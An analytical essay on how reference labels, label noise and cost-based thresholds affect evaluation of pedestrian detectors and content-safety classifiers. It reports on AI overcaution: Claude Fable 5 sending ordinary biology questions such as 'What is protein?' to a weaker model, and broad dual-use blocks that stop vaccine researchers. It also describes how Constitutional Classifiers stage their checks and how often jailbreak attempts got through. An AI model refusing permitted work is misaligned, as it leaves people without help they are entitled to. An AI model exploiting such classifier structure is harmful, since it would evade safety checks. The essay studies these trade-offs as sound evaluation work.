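An accuracy figure for a detector or a safety classifier is only as good as the reference labels behind it. To check those labels, a tester needs an oracle, a source of correct answers independent of both the annotators and the model. Several oracles exist for deciding whether an unclear object is a pedestrian, but there is probably none for deciding whether a post is hateful, so moderation teams have to use substitutes.

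### Outside checks on a pedestrian label

Suppose an annotator uses one camera image to label a dim shape beside the road as a pedestrian. Lidar measures the shape's size and distance without using the image, so it can rule out a shadow or a flat poster. This check gets weaker with distance because the laser beams spread apart. If neighbouring beams are 0.2 degrees apart, they hit points about 17 centimetres apart at 50 metres and 35 centimetres apart at 100. About three points would fall across a person half a metre wide at 50 metres, and only one or two at 100.

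Later frames provide another check as the car approaches. A figure that is 40 pixels tall at 60 metres will be 80 pixels tall at 30 metres, and a car travelling at 50 km/h covers those 30 metres in about two seconds. An annotator can often use the later frame to correct the label on the earlier one, unless the figure has disappeared behind something.

A thermal camera can help distinguish mannequins from people, since mannequins have much the same shape but are usually colder. Two sensors can still fail together. A parked van blocks both the camera and the lidar, so the fact that neither detects anyone is no evidence about whether a child is behind the van.

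In a staged test, engineers know the right answer before any sensor records the scene, because they placed a dummy at a measured position on a test track or a virtual person in a simulator. However, a detector trained under Waymo's rule on mannequins might ignore the dummy. Staged scenes also contain only what the engineers thought of. Engineers who assume that people cross only at crosswalks are unlikely to stage a woman pushing a bicycle across the road elsewhere.

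All these checks concern the physical part of the label. They can show that a person is there, but not whether someone on an electric scooter counts as a pedestrian or a rider.

### People as a standard for detectors

In *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?*, Zhang, Benenson and colleagues (2016) measured how well people find pedestrians in the Caltech test images. Annotators saw each frame alone and in random order, because the detectors worked on single images. They drew a line from the top of each head to the point between the feet, and software turned the line into a box. On a sample of about a tenth of the images, two annotators' results differed by a single box. At a setting that found about 95% of pedestrians, the best detectors of 2015 made ten times as many errors as the people did. Those detectors are now obsolete, so the gap is only of historical interest.

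The experiment also exposed a fault in the dataset. When Zhang and colleagues required boxes to overlap the reference labels by 80% instead of the usual 50%, people no longer outperformed the detectors. Caltech's makers had labelled only some frames of each video, and software had filled in the rest by moving each box in a straight line from one labelled frame to the next. Pedestrians bob up and down as they walk, so most of the boxes were slightly out of place. Detectors trained on those boxes had apparently learned the same offset.

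Zhang and colleagues relabelled the images, this time letting annotators watch the whole video to decide whether a person was there. The boxes from a detector trained on a different dataset had a median overlap of 84% with the new labels and 76% with the old ones. A detector trained on the old labels matched the old labels slightly better (80%) than the new ones (77%), as one would expect if it had learned the fault in its training labels. Correcting the test labels also lowered the measured miss rate of one unchanged detector from 19.2% to 17.2%.

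Hu, Salay and colleagues, in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, propose requiring a detector to tolerate any change to an image that doesn't affect what a person perceives. Each requirement specifies a mathematical change, such as added random noise, along with its permitted range and how each output should respond. For example, if the change moves a pedestrian to the left, the bounding box should move by the same amount, but its size and class should stay the same.

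Hu and colleagues find the permitted range by searching for the largest change that is still invisible according to an image-quality formula based on research into human vision. For one street scene, the limit was a noise variance of 0.067. With a variance of only 0.001, the detector YOLO v4 classified a sign as a traffic light and detected a car it had missed in the original image.

Even if the new detection of the car is correct, it reveals a fault, because the two images look identical to a person and YOLO's outputs differ, so at least one output must be wrong. This technique, called metamorphic testing, finds errors without labels. It can't find an error that the detector makes on both images, and the formula only approximates human vision. Hu and colleagues demonstrated the method on a single image, so the example doesn't show how often YOLO fails.

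### How label errors limit a test

Researchers who recheck driving datasets find many errors. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) estimates that at least 18% of pedestrian annotations in the KITTI dataset are missing or inaccurate. In *The inconvenient truth of ground truth errors in automotive datasets* (2024), Chan, Li and colleagues judged 8.2% of the vehicle boxes in a subset of KITTI to be incorrect.

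Chan and colleagues also relabelled the images under written criteria and found that roughly 10% of the labels were still open to interpretation. One criterion let a box extend three pixels beyond the vehicle, which can make the smallest permitted box 44% larger than it should be. So even for cars, some labels have no single correct version for an auditor to restore.

Across real-world datasets in general, about 5% of labels are wrong, according to research that *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) cites. Errors at that rate can ruin a safety test. Let r be the share of items that a classifier truly gets wrong and e the share of labels that are wrong, and suppose the two kinds of error are independent. With two classes, the test records an error whenever either the classifier or the label is wrong, but not both:

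measured error = r(1 − e) + (1 − r)e

If the classifier's true error rate r is 1% and the label error rate e is 5%, the measured error is 0.0095 + 0.0495 = 0.059, or 5.9%. In a test of 10,000 images, that means 590 apparent errors. In 495 of those, the classifier is right and the label is wrong. Even a perfect classifier would have a measured error of 5%, so the test can't confirm that the true error is 1%.

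A tester who knows e can work backwards:

r = (measured error − e) / (1 − 2e)

The answer is very sensitive to e. With a measured error of 5.9%, it comes out as follows:

| Share of wrong labels (e) | True error (r) |
|---|---|
| 4% | 2.1% |
| 4.5% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 1.0% |
| 5.5% | 0.4% |
| 6% | below zero, so impossible |

To estimate e to within 0.2 percentage points with 95% confidence, a team would have to recheck about 46,000 randomly chosen labels. In *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, Lam and Stork (2003) calculate how many noisy test items are worth one perfectly labelled item, and find that the number can be surprisingly low. With the figures used here, the number is about seven if the tester knows e exactly, but if the tester has to guess e, a larger test set doesn't help.

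Rechecking only the 590 images where the classifier and the label disagree takes less work. With lidar and later frames, a team could confirm 95 classifier errors and correct 495 labels. It would miss the five images where the classifier and the label were both wrong, because they agree on those.

Five is a small number only because the formula assumes that the detector's errors are independent of the annotators'. A detector trained on the same annotators' labels will learn some of their mistakes. If both always overlook people behind glass, the test counts no error for those people. A classifier that perfectly copies annotators with a 5% error rate has a measured error of zero and a true error of 5%. Without independence, a measured error of 5.9% and a label error of 5% show only that the true error is between 0.9% and 10.9%. Lam and Stork also derive bounds for classifiers and labellers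 that aren't independent.

A classifier can also be more accurate than its labels. Cormack and Kołcz, in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, report that labels from users or outside adjudicators have higher error rates than the best spam filters, even when those filters are trained on labels from the same source. This can happen because a filter that learns from many people can average out their random mistakes. But demonstrating it requires messages whose labels everyone trusts, which are much harder to assemble for hate speech than for spam.

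### Substitutes for harm labels

A moderation team can ask the people who wrote the policy to label a test set, as Meta's policy makers do with their few hundred defining examples. This assumes that the writers know what they meant and apply the policy consistently. The team can test for consistency by giving them the same posts again a few weeks later. The writers should also label the posts before they see the classifier's verdicts, which might sway them. The team can use these labels to check whether an annotator has understood the policy, but not whether the policy is good, because if the writers never thought about caste, their labels will have the same gap.

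Expert panels work best when the disagreement depends on something the experts know, such as the meaning of a regional slur, but they have no special authority on questions of value. Experts can also make the same mistakes because they had the same training or because one persuasive member convinced the others, so a panel should record each member's answer before discussing a case. Even then, its verdict may be just another opinion. Where the safety experts and most annotators disagreed about the chatbot conversations that Aroyo's team collected, nothing in the labels shows which side was right.

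Appeals can add information that the annotator never had. A user whose post was removed can explain that they were quoting somebody, or that the slur refers to their own group. But appeals are a poor way to measure errors, because some people don't appeal even when their post was wrongly removed. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 50 users appeal, and reviewers restore 20 posts. That is 40% of the appealed posts, but the error rate for all removals is probably lower, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal. It is 2% only if the other 950 removals were all correct. To estimate it, the platform would need to review a random sample of those 950. Appeals against removals also leave out harmful posts that nobody removed, which the platform discovers only if someone reports them.

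Some appeals produce published precedents. Meta set up the Oversight Board, a body of outside members, to review a small selection of its moderation decisions. The Board publishes its reasons, and its ruling on a post binds Meta unless complying would break the law. In one of its first decisions, in January 2021, the Board overturned the removal of an Instagram post from Brazil that showed symptoms of breast cancer. An automated system had removed the post for nudity, although Meta's rules allowed nudity meant to raise awareness of the disease.

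A developer could use that post as a test case, with more reason to trust its label than one from an anonymous annotator. Like a court's ruling, the Board's ruling partly determines the correct label, whereas lidar measures something that is already there. The ruling is enough to label the next post if the people affected accept the Board's authority and the two posts are similar in every way that matters, which someone still has to judge. The Board also chooses difficult or important cases, so developers can't use its rulings to estimate how often ordinary labels are wrong.

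Metamorphic testing works on text too. A tester can add a spelling mistake to an insult, or replace "Catholics" with "Methodists", and require the same label for both versions. If the labels differ, at least one is wrong, whether they came from a classifier or from people. This assumes that the change shouldn't affect the label, which is reasonable for a spelling mistake but may not hold when a tester replaces a persecuted minority with a powerful majority, because some policies deliberately treat the two differently. The test also misses errors that affect both versions, such as when a classifier flags a harmless joke before and after the change.

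### Estimating accuracy from agreement

In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate how often doctors misjudge patients when nobody knows the right answers. Researchers now use it to estimate two error rates for each annotator, one for hateful posts and one for harmless ones. The method usually starts with the majority labels and measures each annotator's errors against them. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to annotators who seem accurate, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

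A simplified version with three annotators shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose annotator i is right with probability pᵢ on every post, hateful or not, and their errors are independent. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if Aᵢⱼ is the share of posts on which i and j agree,

2Aᵢⱼ − 1 = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1)

Three annotators give three such equations, which is enough to solve for their three accuracies. The solution for the first is

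(2p₁ − 1)² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1)

The table applies this formula to annotators A, B and C in three invented situations:

| Situation | True accuracy (A, B, C) | Agreement (A–B, A–C, B–C) | Estimated accuracy (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 90%, 90%, 80% | 82%, 74%, 74% | 90%, 90%, 80% |
| B copies A | 80%, 80%, 90% | 100%, 74%, 74% | 100%, 100%, 74% |
| All three have the wrong idea about one post in ten | 82%, 82%, 74% | 82%, 74%, 74% | 90%, 90%, 80% |

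If the annotators' errors are independent, the formula recovers each annotator's accuracy without any reference labels. But when B copies A, the formula gives both a perfect score and gives C, the best annotator, the lowest. Errors can also match without deliberate copying, because two annotators with the same trainer may misread a rule in the same way.

The most troubling case is a misunderstanding that all the annotators share, because no calculation based on their agreement, including kappa and other agreement statistics, can detect it. If they all misunderstand reclaimed slurs, for example, they will tend to mislabel posts that contain them, but their agreement will be exactly what it would be without the misunderstanding.

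Two papers on judging classifiers without reference labels describe the same limit. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) points out that evaluation without labels would be entirely solvable if agreement statistics were the same as accuracy statistics. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) defines the correlation between two judges' errors in terms of the true labels, so nobody can calculate it without those labels.

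With four judges, a tester can partly check for correlated errors by solving the equations for each group of three and comparing the answers. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* reports that, in its experiments, error correlations were small when the answers matched and large when they conflicted. The comparison should reveal a pair of annotators who had the same trainer, but it can't reveal a misunderstanding that all four share, for the same reason as with three.

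Scholz's objection to methods that assume one true label per item also applies to Dawid and Skene's method. *On truthing issues in supervised classification* makes the assumption explicit, stating that if two labellers give conflicting labels, at least one must be wrong. That is reasonable when annotators apply a precise policy to a post, but not when they report their own opinions.

### Experiments on dangerous capabilities

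Harm categories for weapons and other dangerous capabilities include the causal claim that a chatbot's reply would help someone do harm, and an experiment can test part of this claim. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a laboratory. The researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on five tasks that model how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers. Assessors who didn't know which group a sample came from measured it against fixed criteria, so nobody had to judge how dangerous a text sounded.

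Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups is 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have more than doubled the chance of success or cut it by three quarters. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, again with a wide range (0.74 to 2.62).

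Before the results came in, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. The prediction for the AI group was far too high, but it took an experiment to show this. If the same people had served as a panel and labelled the models' help as dangerous, their agreement would have made the label look reliable.

How much AI helps novices depends on the task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) tested novices on biology problems that they could solve at a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. A definition of dangerous help therefore needs to specify whether it covers planning and analysis or only help that leads to success in a laboratory.

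A trial's own labels can be wrong too. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalysed records from the laboratory trial. In one step, which participants could do at a computer, they had to choose the right materials. Only four people in the AI group failed this step in the original analysis, because any request that included the right materials passed, even if it also included wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks to see what people had used, and counted 27 failures.

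The correction changes the explanation for the low success rate. Many participants failed after the models gave them bad advice, not only because they lacked practical skill. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how much current models would help.

Even a perfect trial couldn't label individual messages. Participants in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day over as many as 39 sessions, or up to nearly 900 each. The trial recorded whether each person succeeded, but not which replies helped them succeed. A reply may also be useless alone but valuable when combined with others.

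Researchers could in principle test a single reply by showing it to one random group and withholding it from another. If the reply raised the success rate from 6% to 7%, they would need about 9,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The trial with 153 people already cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models and employs one of the trial's authors. It took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it ran.

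METR adds that such trials measure a model's ability and its users' skill together. A reply that didn't help these novices might still help a trained biologist, so its correct label depends on who is likely to read it. Policy writers can use a trial to help decide which kinds of assistance belong in a category. Experts can label individual replies for narrower facts, such as whether the instructions are correct and whether they supply a step that a novice would otherwise lack.

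## Error costs and where to set the threshold

Even with trustworthy labels, developers still have to choose the threshold at which a car brakes or a platform removes a post. The threshold and the error rates it produces are the classifier's operating point. Lowering the threshold causes more false positives, such as braking for a shadow, but fewer false negatives, such as missing a person. The best threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of error.

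### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a classifier gives an input the probability p of belonging to the class. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) C_FP. Doing nothing is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

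(1 − p) C_FP < p C_FN, which rearranges to p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99) = 0.01. The car should then brake even for a shape that has only a 2% chance of being a pedestrian. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and if a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, it is 0.8. Only the ratio matters, so whoever sets the threshold has to compare the two errors but doesn't have to put a price on a death or a deleted post.

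The formula works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 1% of the inputs with a score of 0.01 belong to the class. Liu and colleagues found that their moderation model's scores bunched near 0 and 1 because the model had usually written its conclusion before it gave a probability. They spread the scores out by averaging over several separately generated chains of reasoning. Calibration is also hard to check at low thresholds. If a tester examines 1,000 inputs scored 0.01 and finds the expected ten members of the class, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

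### When violations are rare

Suppose one post in 1,000 violates a platform's policy, and a classifier catches 95% of violations while flagging 1% of other posts. For a million posts, the results are:

| | Violation | No violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flagged posts, about 9%, are violations. The classifier rarely flags a harmless post, but harmless posts outnumber violations by 999 to 1. Catching every violation would hardly change the 9%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. If the platform removed everything flagged, it would delete about 10.5 harmless posts for each violation. That is better than removing nothing only if a miss is more than about 10.5 times as harmful as a wrongful removal.

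The rarity of violations also affects what a score means. Suppose developers calibrate a classifier on a test set in which half the posts are violations, and it gives a post a score of 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1. On the platform, where one post in 1,000 is a violation, the odds start at 1 to 999, so the same evidence raises them to only 19 to 999, a probability of about 1.9%. Developers can make this correction if they know how common violations are on the platform, and if violating and non-violating posts there each look much the same as those in the test set.

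Instead of estimating costs, a platform can aim for a certain precision, as Liu and colleagues' method allows. But precision is an average over all flagged posts, while the formula concerns posts right at the threshold. Even if 90% of flagged posts are violations, most posts just above the threshold may be harmless.

### Pedestrians near and far

A car travelling at 30 km/h needs about 9 metres to stop if its system takes half a second to react and the brakes slow it at 7 m/s². If someone is standing 10 metres ahead, the car has less than a metre to spare, which it covers in about a tenth of a second. At ten frames a second, missing the person in two consecutive frames could cause a collision. If the person is 100 metres away, the system has almost 11 seconds left to detect them, but ordinary recall counts a miss at either distance the same.

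Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, give each pedestrian a weight for how much a miss would matter. They calculate everywhere the person could be after a given time, and everywhere the car could be along its lane. The earliest moment at which the two areas overlap is the worst-case time to collision. A slow car covers little ground, so this time alone could rate someone directly in front of it as safe, and they therefore add distance:

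κ = (2κ_c + κ_d) / 3

Here κ_c depends on the time to collision and κ_d on the distance. Both fall from 1 to 0 along a curve, so a person at half the maximum distance still has a κ_d of 0.75.

Lyssenko and colleagues report detectors' recall separately for pedestrians in a critical zone, meaning those within 20 metres of the car and less than 1.7 seconds from a possible collision. In the nuScenes validation data, this zone contains 159 people, about 2% of all pedestrians, so a detector could miss all of them and lose only about two percentage points of overall recall.

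They also put the weight into training. Their starting point is the focal loss, a common loss for detectors that reduces the influence of objects the detector already recognises well. If p is the probability that the detector gives to the correct class and α is a constant, the new loss is

L = −α (1 − p)^(2 − κ) ln p

When κ is 0, this is the ordinary focal loss. When κ is 1, the loss is five times the ordinary focal loss at p = 0.8, but only 1.25 times at p = 0.2. Most of the extra weight therefore goes to people the detector already finds fairly easily. A fixed penalty for misses would multiply the loss by the same amount at every p.

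The new loss raised recall in the critical zone from 88.1% to 90.6% for one detector and from 91.8% to 95.0% for another, with little change in overall precision. But these gains amount to detecting four or five more people out of 159. Weighting by distance alone gave both detectors the same recall there, so the more elaborate calculation may add little.

Lyssenko and colleagues leave assessing the danger of false positives to future work. They can assign a missed pedestrian to a zone because the dataset records where that person was, but it records no position for a pedestrian the system detected by mistake.

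### False braking and repeated frames

A car that brakes needlessly may be hit from behind or throw its passengers forward, and a driver whose car does this often may switch the system off. Uber's engineers delayed braking by a second because they were worried about false alarms. A detector running at ten frames a second processes 36,000 frames an hour. If it reports a nonexistent pedestrian in one frame in 1,000, a car that brakes each time will brake needlessly 36 times an hour.

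Engineers can make the car wait for several detections in a row. If the errors were independent, three consecutive false detections would occur once in a billion frames, or about once in 28,000 hours. But a poster that looks like a person in one frame will probably look like one in the next, so the real rate will be much higher.

The same problem affects misses. Gauerhof and colleagues' requirement allows a detector to miss a person in one frame in five. If those misses were independent, the detector would miss about 0.03% of people in five consecutive frames. But the misses might not be independent. If 5% of people were hidden or too dark to detect throughout, and the detector missed the others just often enough to keep the average at one frame in five, it would miss about 5% of people in all five frames, more than 150 times as many as if the misses were independent.

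Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues (2024), in *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection*, give an example of such a shared cause. Their detector first found one pedestrian 2.5 seconds before a possible collision and lost the person at about 2.25 seconds, perhaps because something blocked the view. More frames from the same camera don't help while the view is blocked. The paper proposes checking how the image moves between frames, since a sudden change can show that a missing detection is suspect.

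If a car slows gently for a "possible person" and brakes hard only for a definite one, the threshold for slowing can be lower, because slowing gently does little harm if nobody is there.

### Who bears the cost of a moderation error

In moderation, different people usually bear the costs of the two errors:

| | False negative | False positive |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | The people it targets suffer abuse, and some may leave | The speaker loses a post, and readers may lose a news report or a rebuttal |
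| Weapons instructions | The public is at risk if someone uses them | A student or scientist loses an answer, and the public may lose useful research |

The platform chooses the threshold but bears only part of the cost of each error, through complaints, lost users or fines, so it may give other people's costs too little weight. Suppose a missed hateful post costs its target 10 and the platform 5, while a wrongful removal costs the speaker 10 and the platform 1. Considering only its own costs, the platform would set the threshold at 1/6, or 0.17. Counting everyone's costs, the threshold would be 11/26, or 0.42. With these invented figures, the platform removes too much, but a platform that profits from angry arguments might remove too little.

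For hate speech, false positives and false negatives can harm the same group. Classifiers often mistake reclaimed slurs and quoted abuse for hate, and many people who post these belong to the group the policy protects. A lower threshold would catch more of the abuse aimed at them but also block more of their own posts.

Weapons categories have a different problem, because most missed replies cause no harm but a very few could contribute to a disaster. Suppose a disaster is 100 million times as bad as one false refusal. If one missed reply in a million leads to a disaster, the average miss is 100 times as bad as a false refusal, and the threshold is about 0.01. If only one in 100 million does, the two errors are equally bad and the threshold is 0.5. Nobody knows this probability to within a factor of 100, and trials like Hong and colleagues' can't measure it, because they test whether people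 can do the work, not whether they would attack anyone.

The errors also differ in how reversible they are. A platform can restore a deleted joke after an appeal, though restoring a news report two weeks late does less good. It can't take back a working recipe that someone has already copied.

### Adding a review stage

Human review gives a platform a third option between leaving a post up and removing it. If reviewing a post costs r and reviewers are always right, review is the cheapest option when

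r / C_FN < p < 1 − r / C_FP

For example, suppose a platform weights a review at 1, a wrongful removal at 20 and a missed harmful post at 50. Without reviewers, it should remove posts whose probability of being harmful is above 20/70, or about 0.29. With reviewers, it should leave up posts below 0.02, review those between 0.02 and 0.95, and remove those above 0.95 without review. Having reviewers therefore justifies flagging many more posts.

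The savings depend on the reviewers. At three minutes each, the 10,940 flagged posts in the earlier example would take 547 hours to review. While posts wait for review, harmful ones may stay up or harmless ones may stay hidden. Reviewers also make mistakes, which the formula does not account for.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, has published unusually detailed figures for classifiers that block help with weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which starts from a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted categories. For chemical weapons, the permitted categories include explaining high-school chemistry, and the restricted ones include purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes examples for each category, and the classifiers learn from them. One classifier checks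 the user's prompt, and another checks the reply as Claude writes it and can stop it partway.

An early prototype refused about 44% of Claude's ordinary traffic, too much for any company to impose on its customers. To reduce this, Sharma and colleagues expanded the list of permitted categories, adjusted the thresholds and made the training data more varied. They chose the thresholds that caught the most attempts to get around the safeguards while keeping false positives within set limits on several sets of prompts. On one set of longer conversations, for instance, the false-positive rate could rise by at most half a percentage point. They didn't estimate the harm a chemical attack would cause.

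In automated tests of the chemical-weapons version, the guarded system blocked 95% of such attempts, while Claude without the classifiers blocked 14%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Computing costs rose by 23.7%. Refusals of harmless questions rose more noticeably in chemistry, so the average understates the increase for chemists.

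Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the successor. Its first stage is a probe, a very cheap classifier that uses the numbers Claude has already computed while writing its reply. The probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a separate classifier, which considers the prompt and the reply together. A weighted average of the two scores gives the verdict. Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, with computing cost measured relative to the older one:

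| Design | Computing cost | Serious bypasses per 1,000 test queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The final design is by far the cheapest to run, but it refuses slightly more requests than the previous two. Its bypass rate is uncertain because it is based on one serious bypass in about 198,000 attempts.

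Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that the new design requires roughly 1% extra computing and cuts the refusal rate by 87%, from 0.38% for the 2025 system to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, which makes the reduction about 32%. The smaller figure is probably a fairer estimate of the new design's contribution, because the 2025 system used different rules and thresholds.

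Under the threshold formula, the first-stage probe can have a very low threshold because a false alarm uses only a little computing. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic, and fewer than one in 100 of those exchanges end in a refusal. A miss by the probe is still final, since the second classifier never receives that exchange.

Even at a refusal rate of 0.05%, almost all refusals may be false positives. If, hypothetically, one exchange in 100,000 were dangerous and the system caught every dangerous one, 49 of every 50 refusals would be of harmless exchanges. Anthropic's choice would then make sense only if a miss did more than 49 times as much harm as a false refusal. That seems easy to defend for a nerve agent but much harder for an insult.

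### When caution changes the definition

A policy writer who worries about misses can also widen the harm category itself. Suppose a policy forbids help with making biological weapons, and its writers extend it to all of virology "to be safe". Most virology questions are still harmless. The writers have decided that missing a dangerous question is bad enough to justify blocking harmless ones, and they have built that decision into the definition.

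Anthropic's recent safeguards show how difficult it is to tell harmful requests from benign ones. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, hands flagged requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. This makes a false positive less harmful and so justifies a lower threshold. According to ilsoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic expected handoffs in fewer than 5% of sessions, but an immunologist reported triggering one with standard cancer terminology. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" also triggered one, though the model answered normally soon afterwards.

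Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August, while still barring dual-use work (research that can serve both good and harmful ends) such as virology and toxicology. A narrower definition, a higher threshold or a better classifier could each have caused this drop, and the percentage alone doesn't show which one did.

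The definition seems to have widened between older models and Fable. According to Anthropic's September account, quoted in myportal.gr's Greek news report *Η Anthropic απέτρεψε απόπειρα χρήσης της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης για την έρευνα βιολογικών*, safeguards on older models were mainly meant to stop novices from reproducing known biological weapons. Newer models can assist with complex research, and Anthropic said it could no longer be sure they weren't dangerous. It therefore restricted a wide range of dual-use questions "out of an abundance of caution", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors*.

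Anthropic made this change partly out of caution and partly because a more capable model can make a previously harmless question dangerous. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, the company also described five cases in which working scientists had used Claude in ways that could support weapons development, but it could not say that they intended harm. A rule broad enough to stop such work will also stop vaccine researchers who ask the same questions.

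One reason to keep definitions separate from error costs is that widening a definition can keep mistaken blocks from being counted as false positives. If a policy forbids all virology, a blocked vaccine question counts as a correct detection, so the measured false-positive rate can stay low no matter how many researchers the policy obstructs.

Caution can also multiply when two teams each add their own. Suppose policy writers count a question as dangerous if it has at least a 10% chance of helping an attacker, and engineers then block anything with at least a 10% chance of meeting that definition. The system could block a question with a 1% chance of helping an attacker. Each team meant to treat a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, but together they treat it as 99 times as bad.

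Separating content labels from judgments about expected harm also lets developers use one set of labels for different users. *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with trust based AI access* describes how Anthropic lifts some safeguards for approved partners who use Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable. The expected harm from answering a question depends on who asks it, even when the technical content is the same. If the labels include a guess about the typical user, developers may have to relabel the data for each new group.

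The best objection is that policy writers can't define "dangerous" without weighing consequences, because they have to decide how much help is too much. A broad rule may also be the only one annotators can apply, because they can recognise a virology question more easily than a dangerous answer. If the classifier gives harmless and dangerous virology questions the same scores, no threshold can separate them.

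These are good reasons to have a broad rule, but not to call everything it covers dangerous. A policy can have one label for replies that experts judge to supply a missing step towards a weapon, and another for "dual-use virology", with a note that the company blocks it as a precaution. The classifier would block the same questions, but the company could then have experts label a random sample of them and report how many harmless questions it had blocked for each dangerous one.

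The same separation would help in perception. Peng and colleagues class people on scooters as "riders" so that cars brake earlier. An annotation team could instead record just the person and the scooter, and leave the braking distance to the driving software, which engineers can change without relabelling any images.

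## People who adapt to the rule

Developers who choose a threshold usually assume that their choice won't change the inputs. This is nearly true for a pedestrian detector, because people crossing a road want cars to detect them, and some wear bright clothing to make sure. But some people who write banned posts want to avoid detection, so they change their wording when a platform starts removing their posts.

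### When changing a post is worth the cost

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this behaviour as a game. The Jury publishes a classifier. The Contestant may then change an input x to x′, at a cost c(x, x′), before the classifier labels it. In the paper's example, a school prefers children from homes with many books because such children tend to do well. Parents who find out can fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

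Acceptance is worth +1 to the Contestant and rejection −1, so turning a rejection into an acceptance gains 2. The Contestant looks for the cheapest change that would work and makes it if

c(x, x′) < 2

The Jury aims to classify the original inputs correctly. A pedestrian in this game would have no reason to change their input, because detection is already the outcome they want.

Suppose a classifier scores posts for hostility, and posts that score above 5 break the policy. Lowering a post's score by one point makes the post worth 0.8 less to the author, because a more obscure post reaches fewer of the intended readers. Authors will then lower a score by one point (a loss of 0.8) or two (1.6), but not by three (2.4).

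| Original score | Breaks the policy? | If the platform removes posts above 5 | If it removes posts above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No | Stays up unchanged | Author lowers it to 3, and it stays up |
| 5 | No | Stays up unchanged | Author lowers it to 3, and it stays up |
| 6 | Yes | Author lowers it to 5, and it stays up | Removed |
| 7 | Yes | Author lowers it to 5, and it stays up | Removed |
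| 8 | Yes | Removed | Removed |

The stricter cutoff gives the right result for all five posts, but only because the people who wrote the two harmless ones rewrite them. The Jury's payoff doesn't include the effort of rewriting. If those writers don't know the cutoff, or don't see why they should disguise an acceptable post, the platform wrongly removes both posts.

The example assumes that a rewritten post is as harmful as the original. If the author instead makes the post less hostile, the platform has got what it wanted. Parents who buy books and read them with their children aren't cheating either. You can't tell from a lower score alone whether an author has evaded the policy or complied with it.

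Hardt and colleagues built a classifier that anticipates how people will change their behaviour to get past it, and tested it on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated how much each change would disadvantage a spammer. Removing a link to malware, for instance, defeats the purpose of the message. Their classifier beat a standard one even when there was little gaming and the estimates were inaccurate. Writers of hate speech face a roughly similar limit on what they can change, since an insult has to remain recognisable to its audience.

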